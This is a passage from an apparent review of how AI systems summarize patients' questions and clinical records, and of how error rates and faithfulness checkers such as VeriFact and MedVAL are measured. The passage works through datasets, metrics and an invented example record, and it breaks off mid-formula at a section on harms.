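
In one of the paper's samples, a 40-year-old woman has had pain and stiffness in her legs since doing some heavy work. She lists two medicines that haven't helped, two blood test results, and an MRI that showed fluid but no tears. The reference summary is "What is the exact cause for my knee pain and swelling?" Her message doesn't mention her knees or any visible swelling. A swollen knee is a reasonable guess from the fluid, but a model that sticks to what she wrote will match the reference less well. The reference also leaves out the medicines,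 the blood tests and the MRI, all of which a doctor would want to know.

Pictures from a web search are also likely to be clearer and show more typical cases than photographs patients take themselves, so a system will probably do worse on patients' photographs.

Ghosh and colleagues chose this design because they knew of no freely available dataset that combined patients' questions, images of their conditions and summaries. Stock pictures are adequate for testing whether a system can recognize a common symptom and mention it in a sentence, but not for measuring how much a patient's own photograph would help a doctor.

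The practice continues in related tasks. *M3QuestionIng* (2026) extends an existing set of text questions and answers by attaching images that support them.

### How CLIPSyntel writes a summary

CLIPSyntel uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, along with general language models. It has four modules:

1. **Identify the disorder.** GPT-3.5 writes a one-sentence description of each of the 18 disorders, and CLIP finds the three descriptions that best match the image. GPT-3.5 then reads the patient's message and chooses one of the three.
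2. **Generate context.** GPT-3.5 writes a paragraph about the disorder's symptoms and another about the relevant tests and procedures.
3. **Filter the context.** Another model, ImageBind, turns each sentence and the image into vectors. The system keeps a sentence if its cosine similarity to the image, a measure of how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, is above 0.5.
4. **Write the summary.** A language model receives the patient's message and the remaining sentences. The prompt asks for a one-line question that includes the relevant symptoms from the added context.

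The model that writes the summary receives general sentences about one disorder instead of the image. If the photograph shows a swollen left tonsil, the model has no information about which side is swollen unless the patient mentioned it.

The first module chose the right disorder 87% of the time, compared with 84% when the system took CLIP's best match. Always naming the largest category would have been right 35% of the time, so the module can recognize these pictures. If the same error rate applies to the whole dataset, it would choose the wrong disorder for about 390 of the 3,015 questions. The 87% applies only to the 18 listed disorders. The module has no "none of these" option, so it would have to give one of those 18 labels to a patient with an abscess beside the tonsil, which is not on the list.

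A wrong label affects everything that follows. Suppose the first module labels the throat photograph "mouth ulcer". The second module generates sentences about small, painful sores on the cheeks and tongue. The third might remove some of these sentences, but it could easily keep one about a sore, red mouth because the photograph shows a sore, red throat. The fourth produces the summary "How should I treat painful mouth ulcers with a fever?" A doctor who reads only this summary would think the problem was much less urgent than it is.

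Even a correct label can lead to false statements in the summary. A paragraph about swollen tonsils might mention bad breath, and because the model is instructed in the last prompt to include relevant symptoms from that paragraph, the summary could report bad breath in a patient who never mentioned it. Ghosh and colleagues added the filter because GPT-3.5 sometimes produced fabricated or irrelevant text, but the filter checks whether a sentence resembles the picture, so a sentence can pass and still be false of the patient.

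CLIPSyntel scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the text-only versions for all five language models tested. The gain was largest for Llama 2, which rose from 0.188 to 0.249. With GPT-3.5, the best of the five, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.451 to 0.463 and BERTScore from 0.920 to 0.921, gains so small that they could easily come from wording.

### The MMFCM score

Because shared words are a poor measure of medical content, Ghosh and colleagues also proposed a score called MMFCM, the multimodal fact capturing metric. A person lists the relevant facts in the message and the image, counts how many the summary includes, and adds a bonus or penalty for the disorder. As the paper describes it in words,

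MMFCM = (c + b) / n

Here n is the number of relevant facts and c is the number the summary gets right. The adjustment b is 2 if the summary names the right disorder, 1 if the disorder it names is partly right, −1 if it names the wrong one, and 0 if it names none.

The algorithm printed in the paper divides by the number of correct facts in the summary, c, instead of the number of relevant facts, n. To see how much this matters, suppose there are five relevant facts about the patient with the sore throat: a swollen tonsil (the disorder), fever, painful swallowing, trouble opening her mouth, and a past rash with penicillin.

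| What the summary includes | As described, divided by n | As printed, divided by c |
|---|---|---|
| Only the swollen tonsil | (1 + 2) / 5 = 0.6 | (1 + 2) / 1 = 3.0 |
| The other four facts and a wrong disorder | (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6 | (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75 |
| All five facts | (5 + 2) / 5 = 1.4 | (5 + 2) / 5 = 1.4 |

With the denominator as printed, a summary that mentions only the swollen tonsil scores more than twice as high as a complete one, so the denominator is probably a misprint.

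The published averages also fit the version described in words better. The human reference summaries included 88.9% of the relevant facts and had an average MMFCM of 1.86. If they always named the right disorder, the remaining 0.97 came from the bonus, 2/n, so a typical question had about two relevant facts. CLIPSyntel included 81.8% of the facts. If it named the right disorder in 87% of summaries and a wrong one in the rest, its average adjustment before dividing by n would be 0.87 × 2 − 0.13 = 1.61. Dividing by two and adding 0.818 gives about 1.6, the score in the paper. This calculation is rough, and the match could be a coincidence.

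The score has problems even with the right denominator. The first two summaries in the example both get 0.6, but they aren't equally useful. "What should I do about my swollen tonsil?" leaves out every sign that the patient needs to be seen tonight. The other summary names the wrong disorder but includes the fever, the trouble opening her mouth and the penicillin rash. A doctor who can also see the photograph would find that summary much more useful.

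If most questions have only about two relevant facts, the disorder affects the score even more. A summary that names only the disorder would score (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5, while one that gets the other fact right but the disorder wrong would score (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. MMFCM also doesn't penalize fabricated facts other than a wrong disorder, so a summary could add a made-up heart condition without losing a point.

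### What the human raters found

A team of medical students led by a doctor rated summaries for a random tenth of the dataset, or about 300 questions. They compared summaries from GPT-3.5 given only the patient's text, GPT-3.5 also given information about the disorder identified from the image, and the full CLIPSyntel system, along with the human-written reference summaries.

| Summary | Overall rating, 1 to 5 | Factual recall | Omission rate | MMFCM |
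|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text only | 3.40 | 0.748 | 0.235 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 with disorder information | 3.51 | 0.792 | 0.222 | 1.52 |
| CLIPSyntel | 3.62 | 0.818 | 0.222 | 1.60 |
| Human reference | 4.10 | 0.889 | 0.144 | 1.86 |

Factual recall, the share of facts that a summary includes, rose by 7 points from the text-only version to CLIPSyntel. The omission rate fell by just over 1 point when the researchers added information about the disorder, but it didn't fall further with the full system, which still left out more than a fifth of the facts. Ghosh and colleagues describe the improvements in both measures as "substantial", which is too strong for omissions.

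CLIPSyntel's recall and omission rate add up to 1.04. We'd expect them to add up to 1, since a summary either includes a fact or leaves it out. The raters must have counted the two differently, and the paper doesn't explain how.

MMFCM rose from 0.90 to 1.52, far more than the other measures, when the system gave GPT-3.5 information about the disorder it had identified. Recall accounts for only 0.04 of this increase, so nearly all of it must have come from naming the disorder, which is unsurprising given the information GPT-3.5 received.

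The human-written reference summaries scored only 4.1 out of 5 and left out about 14% of the facts. ROUGE and BERTScore measure how closely a model's summary matches these references, so a model could score lower for including a fact that the reference left out.

The overall ratings are also less precise than they look. If individual ratings typically varied by about one point, the averages of two separate groups of 300 would need to differ by about 0.16 to rule out chance. The full gain of 0.22 exceeds that, but neither of the two 0.11 steps does. Having the same people rate all versions of each summary would make the comparison more precise. The paper doesn't report how well the raters agreed or whether they knew which system had written each summary.

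The paper's examples suggest that the image often added little. In one, a parent writes about a 16-month-old girl who has a red, itchy rash and sleeps badly. GPT-3.5's text-only summary and CLIPSyntel's summary contain almost the same facts, all of which are in the parent's message. Both omit that the problem has lasted three or four months and that the father has severe allergies.

### The Hindi-English version

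Many patients in India mix Hindi and English in the same sentence. *MedSumm* (Ghosh, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version of the dataset for them, called MMCQS, with the same number of samples. The questions are in mixed Hindi and English, and the summaries are in English.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 to convert English questions into mixed Hindi and English, guided by examples that experts had prepared. Annotators rated the language mixing in 80 of the results, and the ratings averaged 3.2 out of 5. The paper calls this reasonable quality, but it isn't strong evidence that the text resembles what patients write. A model that does well on MMCQS may have learned to read only the mixed Hindi and English that GPT-3.5 produces. In a typical item, neither the wording nor the image comes from the patient.

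Three postgraduate medical students annotated the dataset over about four months. Their average quality ratings rose from 3.5 to 4.8 for fluency and from 3.01 to 4.7 for adequacy after they reviewed and discussed one another's work. Some of this increase probably reflects real corrections, but people tend to rate a text well when they have just fixed it together, so an outside reader would have been a better judge.

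MedSumm is closer to modern vision-language models than CLIPSyntel is because, like MedGemma, it feeds the encoded image to the language model. The language model can therefore use details of the image as well as the name of a disorder. The researchers trained five open models on 80% of the dataset, with and without the images, and tested them on 15%. Students led by a doctor then rated summaries for a random 10% of the dataset. Each cell gives the score without the image, then with it.

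| Model | ROUGE-1 | Factual recall | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 39.9 → 46.8 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.35 → 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6 → 42.5 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.29 → 0.30 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.6 → 45.1 | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.33 → 0.36 |
| FLAN-T5 | 36.3 → 41.5 | 0.28 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.33 |
| Zephyr 7B | 36.7 → 44.6 | 0.38 → 0.36 | 0.26 → 0.29 |

With images, ROUGE-1 rose by 5 to 8 points for every model, but the summaries contained hardly any more correct facts. The fabrication rate rose for four of the five models. These increases are small enough to be noise, so the safest conclusion is that the images didn't reduce fabrication. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless write that the human ratings, including the fabrication rate, support the models that use images.

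ROUGE may have risen without a similar rise in recall because of how the annotators wrote the references. They revised each summary to match a picture of a known disorder. A model trained with these pictures can learn to name the disorder in the annotators' wording, which increases the number of words it shares with the references.

*MedSumm* also claims an improvement in MMFCM, but its table gives no MMFCM scores for the text-only models to compare against. Its scores can't be compared with those for CLIPSyntel either, because *MedSumm* takes the relevant facts from the reference summary instead of the patient's message and image. Under this rule, a reference summary compared with itself should score at least 1, but the table gives 0.87.

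Some errors were serious. Llama 2 and Vicuna sometimes added statements that had nothing to do with the patient's question, while Mistral and Zephyr did so less often. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the system may put false information in the summary if the picture shows anything other than the 18 symptoms. A clinic couldn't prevent this, since patients don't know which symptoms the system covers.

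*HealthAlignSumm*, a follow-up by the same group (Ghosh, Acharya and colleagues), moves from single questions to whole doctor-patient conversations, again with mixed languages and images.

### Finding the right summary from the text alone

*M3Retrieve* (Acharya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses MMQS for a search task. Given a patient's question and picture, a model must find the matching summary in a pool of 228,887. The metric is nDCG@10. Because each question has only one correct summary, its score is 1 / log₂(r + 1), where r is that summary's rank, or 0 if the rank is below tenth. A summary ranked first scores 1, and one ranked second scores 0.63. The published scores are averages across questions, multiplied by 100.

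NV-Embed, a text-only model, scored an average of 89.7, so it must have ranked the correct summary first for at least 72% of the questions. MM-Embed, the best model that also used the picture, scored 76.3.

This doesn't prove that the pictures hurt performance, because the models differ in other ways. For example, several of the image-and-text models can read only 77 tokens, so they miss the end of a long question. But NV-Embed's result does show that the text is usually enough to identify the right summary. Acharya and colleagues designed the task to require both text and images, yet they group it with those that are "predominantly textual". The sentences that annotators added to the questions may make the right summary even easier to identify, since a phrase such as "my tonsils" points to the right group of summaries.

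The pool probably still contains the original summary of each question alongside the rewritten one, since its size is exactly the 225,872 original samples plus the 3,015 from MMQS. Only the rewritten summary counts as correct, so a model that ranked the original first and the rewritten one second would get 0.63 points, even if a doctor would find both equally useful.

Finding an existing summary is also easier than writing one. A search model can't invent a symptom or leave out a medicine, so a high score on this task is only weak evidence that the model would help a doctor.

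### Patients' own photographs

Other datasets do use real photographs from patients, though none of those below includes a question-summarization task. DermaVQA, a collection of skin questions, contains 2,945 photographs from 998 patient queries, about three per query, compared with one per question in MMQS. Google's SCIN dataset has skin photographs from volunteers recruited through advertisements. The volunteers answered a survey about their condition but didn't write questions in their own words.

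These collections also show more clearly what patients leave out. Yim and colleagues filled in their form of skin questions for each DermaVQA query, and could record the onset of the problem in only 60% of cases, whether it itched in 54% and the patient's age in 42%. A good summary might need to list these missing details for the doctor. Doing so would not improve its ROUGE score unless the reference summary also listed them, and MMFCM counts only facts that the patient supplied.

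*MedRealMM* provides the strongest recent evidence that patients' own images help. Its 5,620 consultations took place on the Chinese platform JD Health in 2025 and 2026, and each includes one to ten images that the patient uploaded. The model being tested receives the conversation up to a difficult point and must write the doctor's next reply. A judge model then scores the reply using criteria that physicians have reviewed for each case, adding points for good content and deducting them for unsafe or unsupported statements.

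Adding the images raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points out of 100, nearly doubling some scores. The few medical models that accept images gained less than 6 points. These gains are much more convincing than CLIPSyntel's, because the images were the patients' own and the rating criteria didn't depend on matching a reference's wording.

These results still overstate how much a photograph would help in an ordinary consultation. The researchers used a language model to select the moments when the doctor needed the images to reply well. Many of the images may have been lab reports or prescriptions, where the model mainly has to read text. The researchers also excluded cases that depended mostly on features that could identify the patient, which probably removed many photographs of faces.

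On the full benchmark, doctors' original replies scored higher than those of any model tested. However, the researchers had used the doctors' replies to draft the scoring criteria, which may have favored the doctors. On a sample of 200 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.7 and the original replies scored 50.3. Doctors who had plenty of time and could look things up scored 60.1. Newer models may do better.

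The doctors outperformed the models most clearly when the right next step was to ask the patient for more information. They scored about 70 at this stage, and every model scored below 50. A model that writes summaries needs a similar skill. If the patient with the sore throat hadn't mentioned whether she could open her mouth, the most useful line in her summary might be a note that the doctor should ask.

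## Errors in generated clinical summaries

Doctors often read a summary of a patient's record because they have no time to read the full record, so they depend on the summary being faithful. A summary is faithful if its source supports every statement in it.

A summary can be faithful to the chart and still be wrong. If a nurse forgets to ask a patient about allergies and records that she has none, a summary that repeats this is faithful but incorrect. A summary can also be correct but unfaithful, for example if it lists asthma that the patient has but no note mentions. The model must have guessed the diagnosis, and its next guess may be wrong.

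Some statements in generated summaries are inferred from the chart, so they are neither recorded there nor simply made up. If the chart lists metformin, a common diabetes drug, a model may write "type 2 diabetes". That is probably right, although doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that medical inference isn't the same as fabrication and that many earlier studies ignored the difference. The argument is reasonable for conclusions that any doctor would draw. But if a summary presents an inference as a recorded diagnosis, readers can't tell that nobody made that diagnosis.

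### One record and a flawed summary

Here is an invented record of the patient's hospital stay:

- Emergency note, Friday: Left-sided sore throat for four days, fever, trouble opening the mouth. Rash with penicillin as a child. Mother has diabetes.
- CT report, Friday: Fluid beside the left tonsil, possible early abscess. 2 cm nodule in the thyroid gland; ultrasound advised.
- Ward note, Saturday: Needle drew no pus. Started clindamycin (an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin).
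- Ward note, Sunday: Fever gone. Home on clindamycin for seven days.

A model summarizes it like this: "Woman with diabetes admitted with fever and a sore throat. CT showed an abscess beside the right tonsil, larger than on the previous scan. Clindamycin started Friday. Fever resolved. Home on clindamycin for seven days."

| In the summary | In the record | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| "larger than on the previous scan" | No previous scan | Fabrication |
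| "the right tonsil" | The left tonsil | Contradiction |
| "with diabetes" | Her mother has diabetes | Wrong attribution |
| "started Friday" | Started Saturday | Wrong time |
| "showed an abscess" | "possible early abscess" | Lost uncertainty |
| Nothing | Penicillin rash; thyroid nodule and advice to have an ultrasound | Omission |

The first five are fabrications in the broad sense, because the record doesn't support them, and many papers count them together as hallucinations. In the narrow sense, a fabrication adds something the record never mentions, while a contradiction conflicts with what it says.

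Errors in generated clinical summaries differ greatly in severity. A start date that is off by one day will rarely matter. But leaving out a patient's penicillin rash could put her in danger, and leaving out a nodule could delay a cancer diagnosis.

Real summaries contain similar mistakes. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary described a patient's moderate heart valve narrowing as severe. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model wrote that a doctor had increased the dose of a diabetes drug because the disease was getting worse, but the recorded reason was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 14 of the surgeons' 17 lowest ratings for correctness involved apparent mistakes about the number of days since an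 operation.

### Checking every sentence

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check LLM-generated notes of mock primary care consultations, sentence by sentence. The researchers tested 18 setups, mostly different prompts and workflows for GPT-4, on 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript, looking for unsupported sentences in the note and relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

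| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that fabrications are more likely than omissions to cause harm, because a larger share of them were major. That is true of a single error, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications. The fabrication and omission rates also have different denominators. The omission rate is calculated over all the sentences in the transcript, which makes omissions look rare because much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in a note.

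Even a rate of 1.5% per sentence adds up. If each sentence has a probability p of containing a fabrication and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a summary of n sentences is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a fabrication rate of p = 0.015 per sentence and n = 20 sentences, the chance that a summary contains at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.985²⁰, or about 26%. A doctor who read ten such summaries in a day would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fabrication. The chance of a major fabrication in a single summary is about 12%. Errors in real notes probably cluster, because a confusing consultation can cause several at once. Fewer summaries would then contain errors, but each of those would contain more on average.

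The average of 1.47% also combines different setups. When GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts before writing, its 25 notes contained 54 fabrications, more than a quarter of the total for all 450 notes. One of the best setups produced two major fabrications and no major omissions, but the researchers had revised its prompts several times after seeing earlier results, so it might do worse on new consultations. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, and the initial prompts came from the company's product.

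### Error rates in newer tools

Doctors who use summarizing tools at work complain mostly about omissions. In the chart review study that included the heart valve error, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that they flagged 46 omissions and only 5 fabrications. In a Stanford trial, doctors gave feedback on 100 hospital summaries. TechTarget reports that they found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and fabrications in 2%, and rated about 88% as having no potential for harm. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, 84% of accuracy ratings were high, but 45% of thoroughness ratings were negative.

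The low fabrication rates may partly reflect how these doctors worked, since a plausible false statement is easy to miss unless the reader checks it. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers compared GPT-4's summaries with the original notes and found fabrications in 42% and omissions in 47%. The study's design inflated the fabrication rate, though. In 15 instances, the model filled in words that had been blacked out for privacy, and notes used in a hospital wouldn't have those gaps.

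The most detailed recent count of errors covers AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a visit note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial products and obtained 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 proposed possible errors, then it and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute them, and a third model decided when they disagreed. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians rechecked samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33.

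Many of the errors involved allergies and medicines. Two of the products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. One note described the rash even though the clinician had said during the call that an examination was impossible.

Fox and colleagues then changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. On a sample of the notes, the model confirmed 9.3% of the proposed errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. The headline figure of 31.3% comes from the strict end of that range and is probably too low. A physician reviewed nine proposed errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and found that all nine were real.

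Error rates also depend on the unit counted. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier studies of scribes, but only 23.1% in this one. The gap nearly disappears when the unit is the note. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and physicians who checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reported them in 18%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published fabrication rates in medical summaries. The lowest figure, from Asgari and colleagues, is a share of sentences and would be many times higher as a share of notes.

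### A rating form and two automatic checkers

The PDSQI-9 is a form doctors use to rate a whole summary. According to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), the doctor judges whether the summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible and succinct, and whether it cites its sources, combines the facts into an understanding of the patient, and avoids stigmatizing language. Some items use a five-point scale and others are yes/no.

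Seven physicians used the form to give 779 ratings of summaries for 200 patients. Its reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.867 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the researchers used a version of this statistic that describes the average of several raters. If k raters have an average with reliability R, the reliability of one rater is

R / (k − (k − 1)R)

A reliability of 0.867 for the average of five raters corresponds to about 0.57 for a single rater. The researchers had also told some models to make mistakes, and raters agree more easily when some summaries are obviously bad. A hospital that has one doctor rate each summary should therefore expect much less consistent scores. Each rating took about ten minutes. The single score for accuracy doesn't show how many errors a summary contained or how serious they were.

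*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automates the check for faithfulness. A language model splits the summary into short claims, and software searches the patient's record for up to 50 facts relevant to each claim. A model judge then labels each claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". In the flawed summary above, the judge should label the abscess beside the right tonsil "not supported" and the previous scan "not addressed".

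To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labeled 13,290 statements from the hospital summaries of 100 patients, with three clinicians per statement. The researchers tried splitting the summaries into whole sentences as well as short claims. These are the best results for summaries that a model had written:

| | VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' consensus | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
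| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Short claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues compare the 92.7% with the 88.5% and suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. This comparison mixes sentences with claims. It also favors VeriFact, because matching a consensus is easier than matching another individual. The results do show that VeriFact is about as reliable as one clinician on this task. Fox and colleagues report that the best agreement had risen to 93.2% by 2026.

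Most of this agreement is on statements that the record supports. When at least one of the three clinicians had labeled a claim "not supported", agreement among them was 34%. If one clinician objects and the other two agree on a different label, one of the three pairs matches, which gives 33%, so the typical disputed claim probably had a single objector. Because agreement on these claims is so low, the clinicians' labels are a weak standard for testing whether VeriFact catches unsupported claims.

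VeriFact treats the record as true, so it would accept the nurse's false entry about allergies. It also rejects true statements that aren't in the record. Doctors' summaries contained many such statements because the doctors had talked to the patient and read notes that weren't in the dataset. On short claims from these summaries, VeriFact's agreement with the consensus was 79.2%, even when "not supported" and "not addressed" counted as the same label.

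MedVAL, from Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, also grades severity:

| Level | Risk | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No review needed |
| 2 | Low | Review optional |
| 3 | Moderate | An expert must review the text |
| 4 | High | An expert must rewrite the text |

The method trains a checker without labels from doctors. One model writes a clean text and a copy with errors of a chosen severity, and a second model estimates the severity of the errors in each. The checker is trained only on examples where the chosen and estimated severities roughly match. Twelve physicians then graded 840 test outputs, including summaries, simplified radiology reports and translations.

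The small open version, MedVAL-4B, flagged 83.9% of the outputs that physicians had rated unsafe (level 3 or 4) and correctly passed 75.2% of the safe ones. GPT-4o without this training flagged nearly as many unsafe outputs (83.5%) and passed more of the safe ones (86.1%). With the training, GPT-4o assigned the four levels more accurately but flagged fewer unsafe outputs (79.2%).

The researchers had asked for errors in about three-quarters of the test outputs, so unsafe texts were much more common than they are likely to be in a hospital. If 50 of every 1,000 real summaries were unsafe and MedVAL-4B performed as it did in the test, it would flag 42 of them, along with about 236 of the 950 safe ones, so only 15% of its warnings would be correct.

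### Why omissions are harder to find

A reviewer can point to a fabricated sentence and look it up, but an omission leaves nothing to point to. The reviewer must read the source, decide which facts matter and look for each one in the summary. The two rates show the difference:

fabrication rate = unsupported statements / all statements in the summary

omission rate = important facts missing from the summary / all important facts in the source

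Anyone with the summary can count its statements. To count the important facts in the source, someone first has to decide what is important.

Model judges undercounted omissions in radiology reports, and they also undercount them in visit notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) created 500 pairs of visit notes that differed by one error. They tested eight judge designs on telling the flawed note from the clean one, where random guessing would score 0.5. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

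Rewording the instructions didn't help the judges much, but they improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even the most sensitive version flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the complete notes. Omissions were especially hard to detect when the note mentioned the omitted fact under another heading.

Both people and models have difficulty judging which details are important. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details without a written guide, their agreement (kappa) was 0.18. A different pair of models, given a guide, had a kappa of 0.66. *CARE* (2026), a system that flags both fabrications and omissions, had a loss of 6.7% on omissions in short visit notes by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's, because the two clinicians agreed less about which omissions mattered.

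Lin and colleagues use doctors' past choices to learn what is important, rather than asking a model. For 5,000 hospital admissions, they had GPT-5 mini mark which of 2.9 million sentences in the notes the doctor had included in the summary. They then trained a small model to predict these choices. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to include, and a model judge checks which of them the generated summary leaves out.

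Two doctors reviewed the top ten suggested omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions. When GPT-5 mini judged importance instead, the figure was 3.3. The true number of omissions could be higher because the doctors saw only the top suggestions, but some of those they confirmed may have repeated the same fact. If doctors usually leave out something important, such as a patient's trouble paying for medicine, the method will learn that it doesn't belong in a summary.

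### Errors in image reports

A summary can misstate a scan because the model misread the radiologist's report or because the report itself was wrong. VeriFact and MedVAL compare one text with another, so they can detect only the first problem. If a model drafts a CT report with an invented thyroid nodule and the discharge summary repeats the finding, both tools will probably miss the error.

A serious error can be only a few words long. In one MedVAL example, the findings of a chest X-ray report ruled out signs of pneumonia, but the generated conclusion ended with "Suggestive of pneumonia". A physician rated the conclusion high-risk, while an untrained model judge rated it low-risk. In the emergency department study, GPT-4 made the opposite error, reporting an abnormal pelvic CT scan as normal.

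References to earlier scans are a particular problem in generated reports. Radiologists compare new scans with old ones, so their reports are full of phrases such as "unchanged" and "larger than before". A model trained on these reports can repeat such phrases even when it has only one scan. A doctor who reads an invented "unchanged" could conclude that a tumor is harmless, and an invented "larger" could lead to needless surgery. Aali and colleagues list false comparisons as a separate type of error, as GREEN does. Simple software could catch many of them by checking whether the model received an earlier scan.

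Models also confuse left and right when they summarize reports. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which covers reports on the removal of blood clots from brain arteries, 44.7% of all fabrications named the wrong side and another 30.7% named the wrong reopened artery. The researchers suggest that the models mix up these terms because they appear so often in the reports. The models tested included small ones such as Mistral 7B, and larger ones may do better.

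All of these examples start from written text, so they don't show how often current models invent findings or earlier scans when they draft a report from an image.

### Accuracy and confident errors

More accurate models should make fewer dangerous errors, but the errors that remain may be just as hard to spot. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 open models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could cause real harm if a doctor acted on them. The researchers called an answer confident if a model gave nearly the same answer each time they repeated the question.

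| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Results of one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

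The multi-step search was more accurate than the single search, but it made confident, dangerous errors more often. Wind and colleagues conclude that safety did not track accuracy. That seems too strong, because high-risk errors made up between 40% and 47% of wrong answers in every row, so they fell roughly in proportion to total errors. The study also doesn't show that larger models make more confident errors, because the models differed in many ways besides size.

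The evidence is stronger that a model's confidence would be a poor guide to which answers a doctor should check. When the models had only the question, their average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors, and more accurate models were no less confident when they were wrong. Models that diagnose from images seem to have the same weakness. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that many open and medical models attempted nearly every case and were frequently wrong, often with medium to high confidence. Neither test involved writing a report or a summary.

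### Comparisons with clinicians' summaries

In Fox and colleagues' study of judges, models compared 98 clinician-written notes with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in the British set and 7.1 in the American one. Most of the British discrepancies were missing facts, but the notes also lost uncertainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The AI scribes averaged only 1.1 confirmed findings per note, but that count includes only findings that a panel tried and failed to refute, so the two counts can't show whether clinicians or AI scribes write better notes.

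A fair comparison of model-written and expert-written summaries applies the same standard to both, and the results depend on the task. In the best-known study, Van Veen and colleagues found that model-written summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were as good as experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%, as *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cautions that this result may not extend to discharge reports, which draw on a whole hospital stay.

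Other comparisons favor clinicians. In the study of simulated primary care records, the AI summary had the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored higher than generated ones for correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06). Human summaries also scored higher than ChatGPT-4o's (5.2 against 4.5) in *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*. Some of the largest gaps were in the consistency of places and times. Newer models might close these gaps.

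Clinicians and models can make different types of errors even when their totals are similar. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, the clinicians fabricated slightly more than GPT-4 but omitted less. In a software vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, raters instead found more fabrications in AI notes, with 31% of them affected compared with 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits.

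Whether a model's summaries appear better than physicians' can also depend on how quality is measured. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that physicians revising summaries of 100 hospital stays changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of other physicians' text. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model's summaries were better. But the senior doctors who reviewed the summaries flagged more inaccuracies in the versions that had started as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Physicians don't correct errors they haven't noticed, so a fluent summary can need less editing than a more accurate one.

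## What happens when clinicians and patients rely on the output

A doctor who notices a serious error in a summary can delete it before it does any harm. The error causes lasting harm only if everyone misses it, someone acts on it, and nobody can reverse the action in time.

### From an error to a harm

For N outputs, the expected number of lasting harms is

N × e × m × a × r

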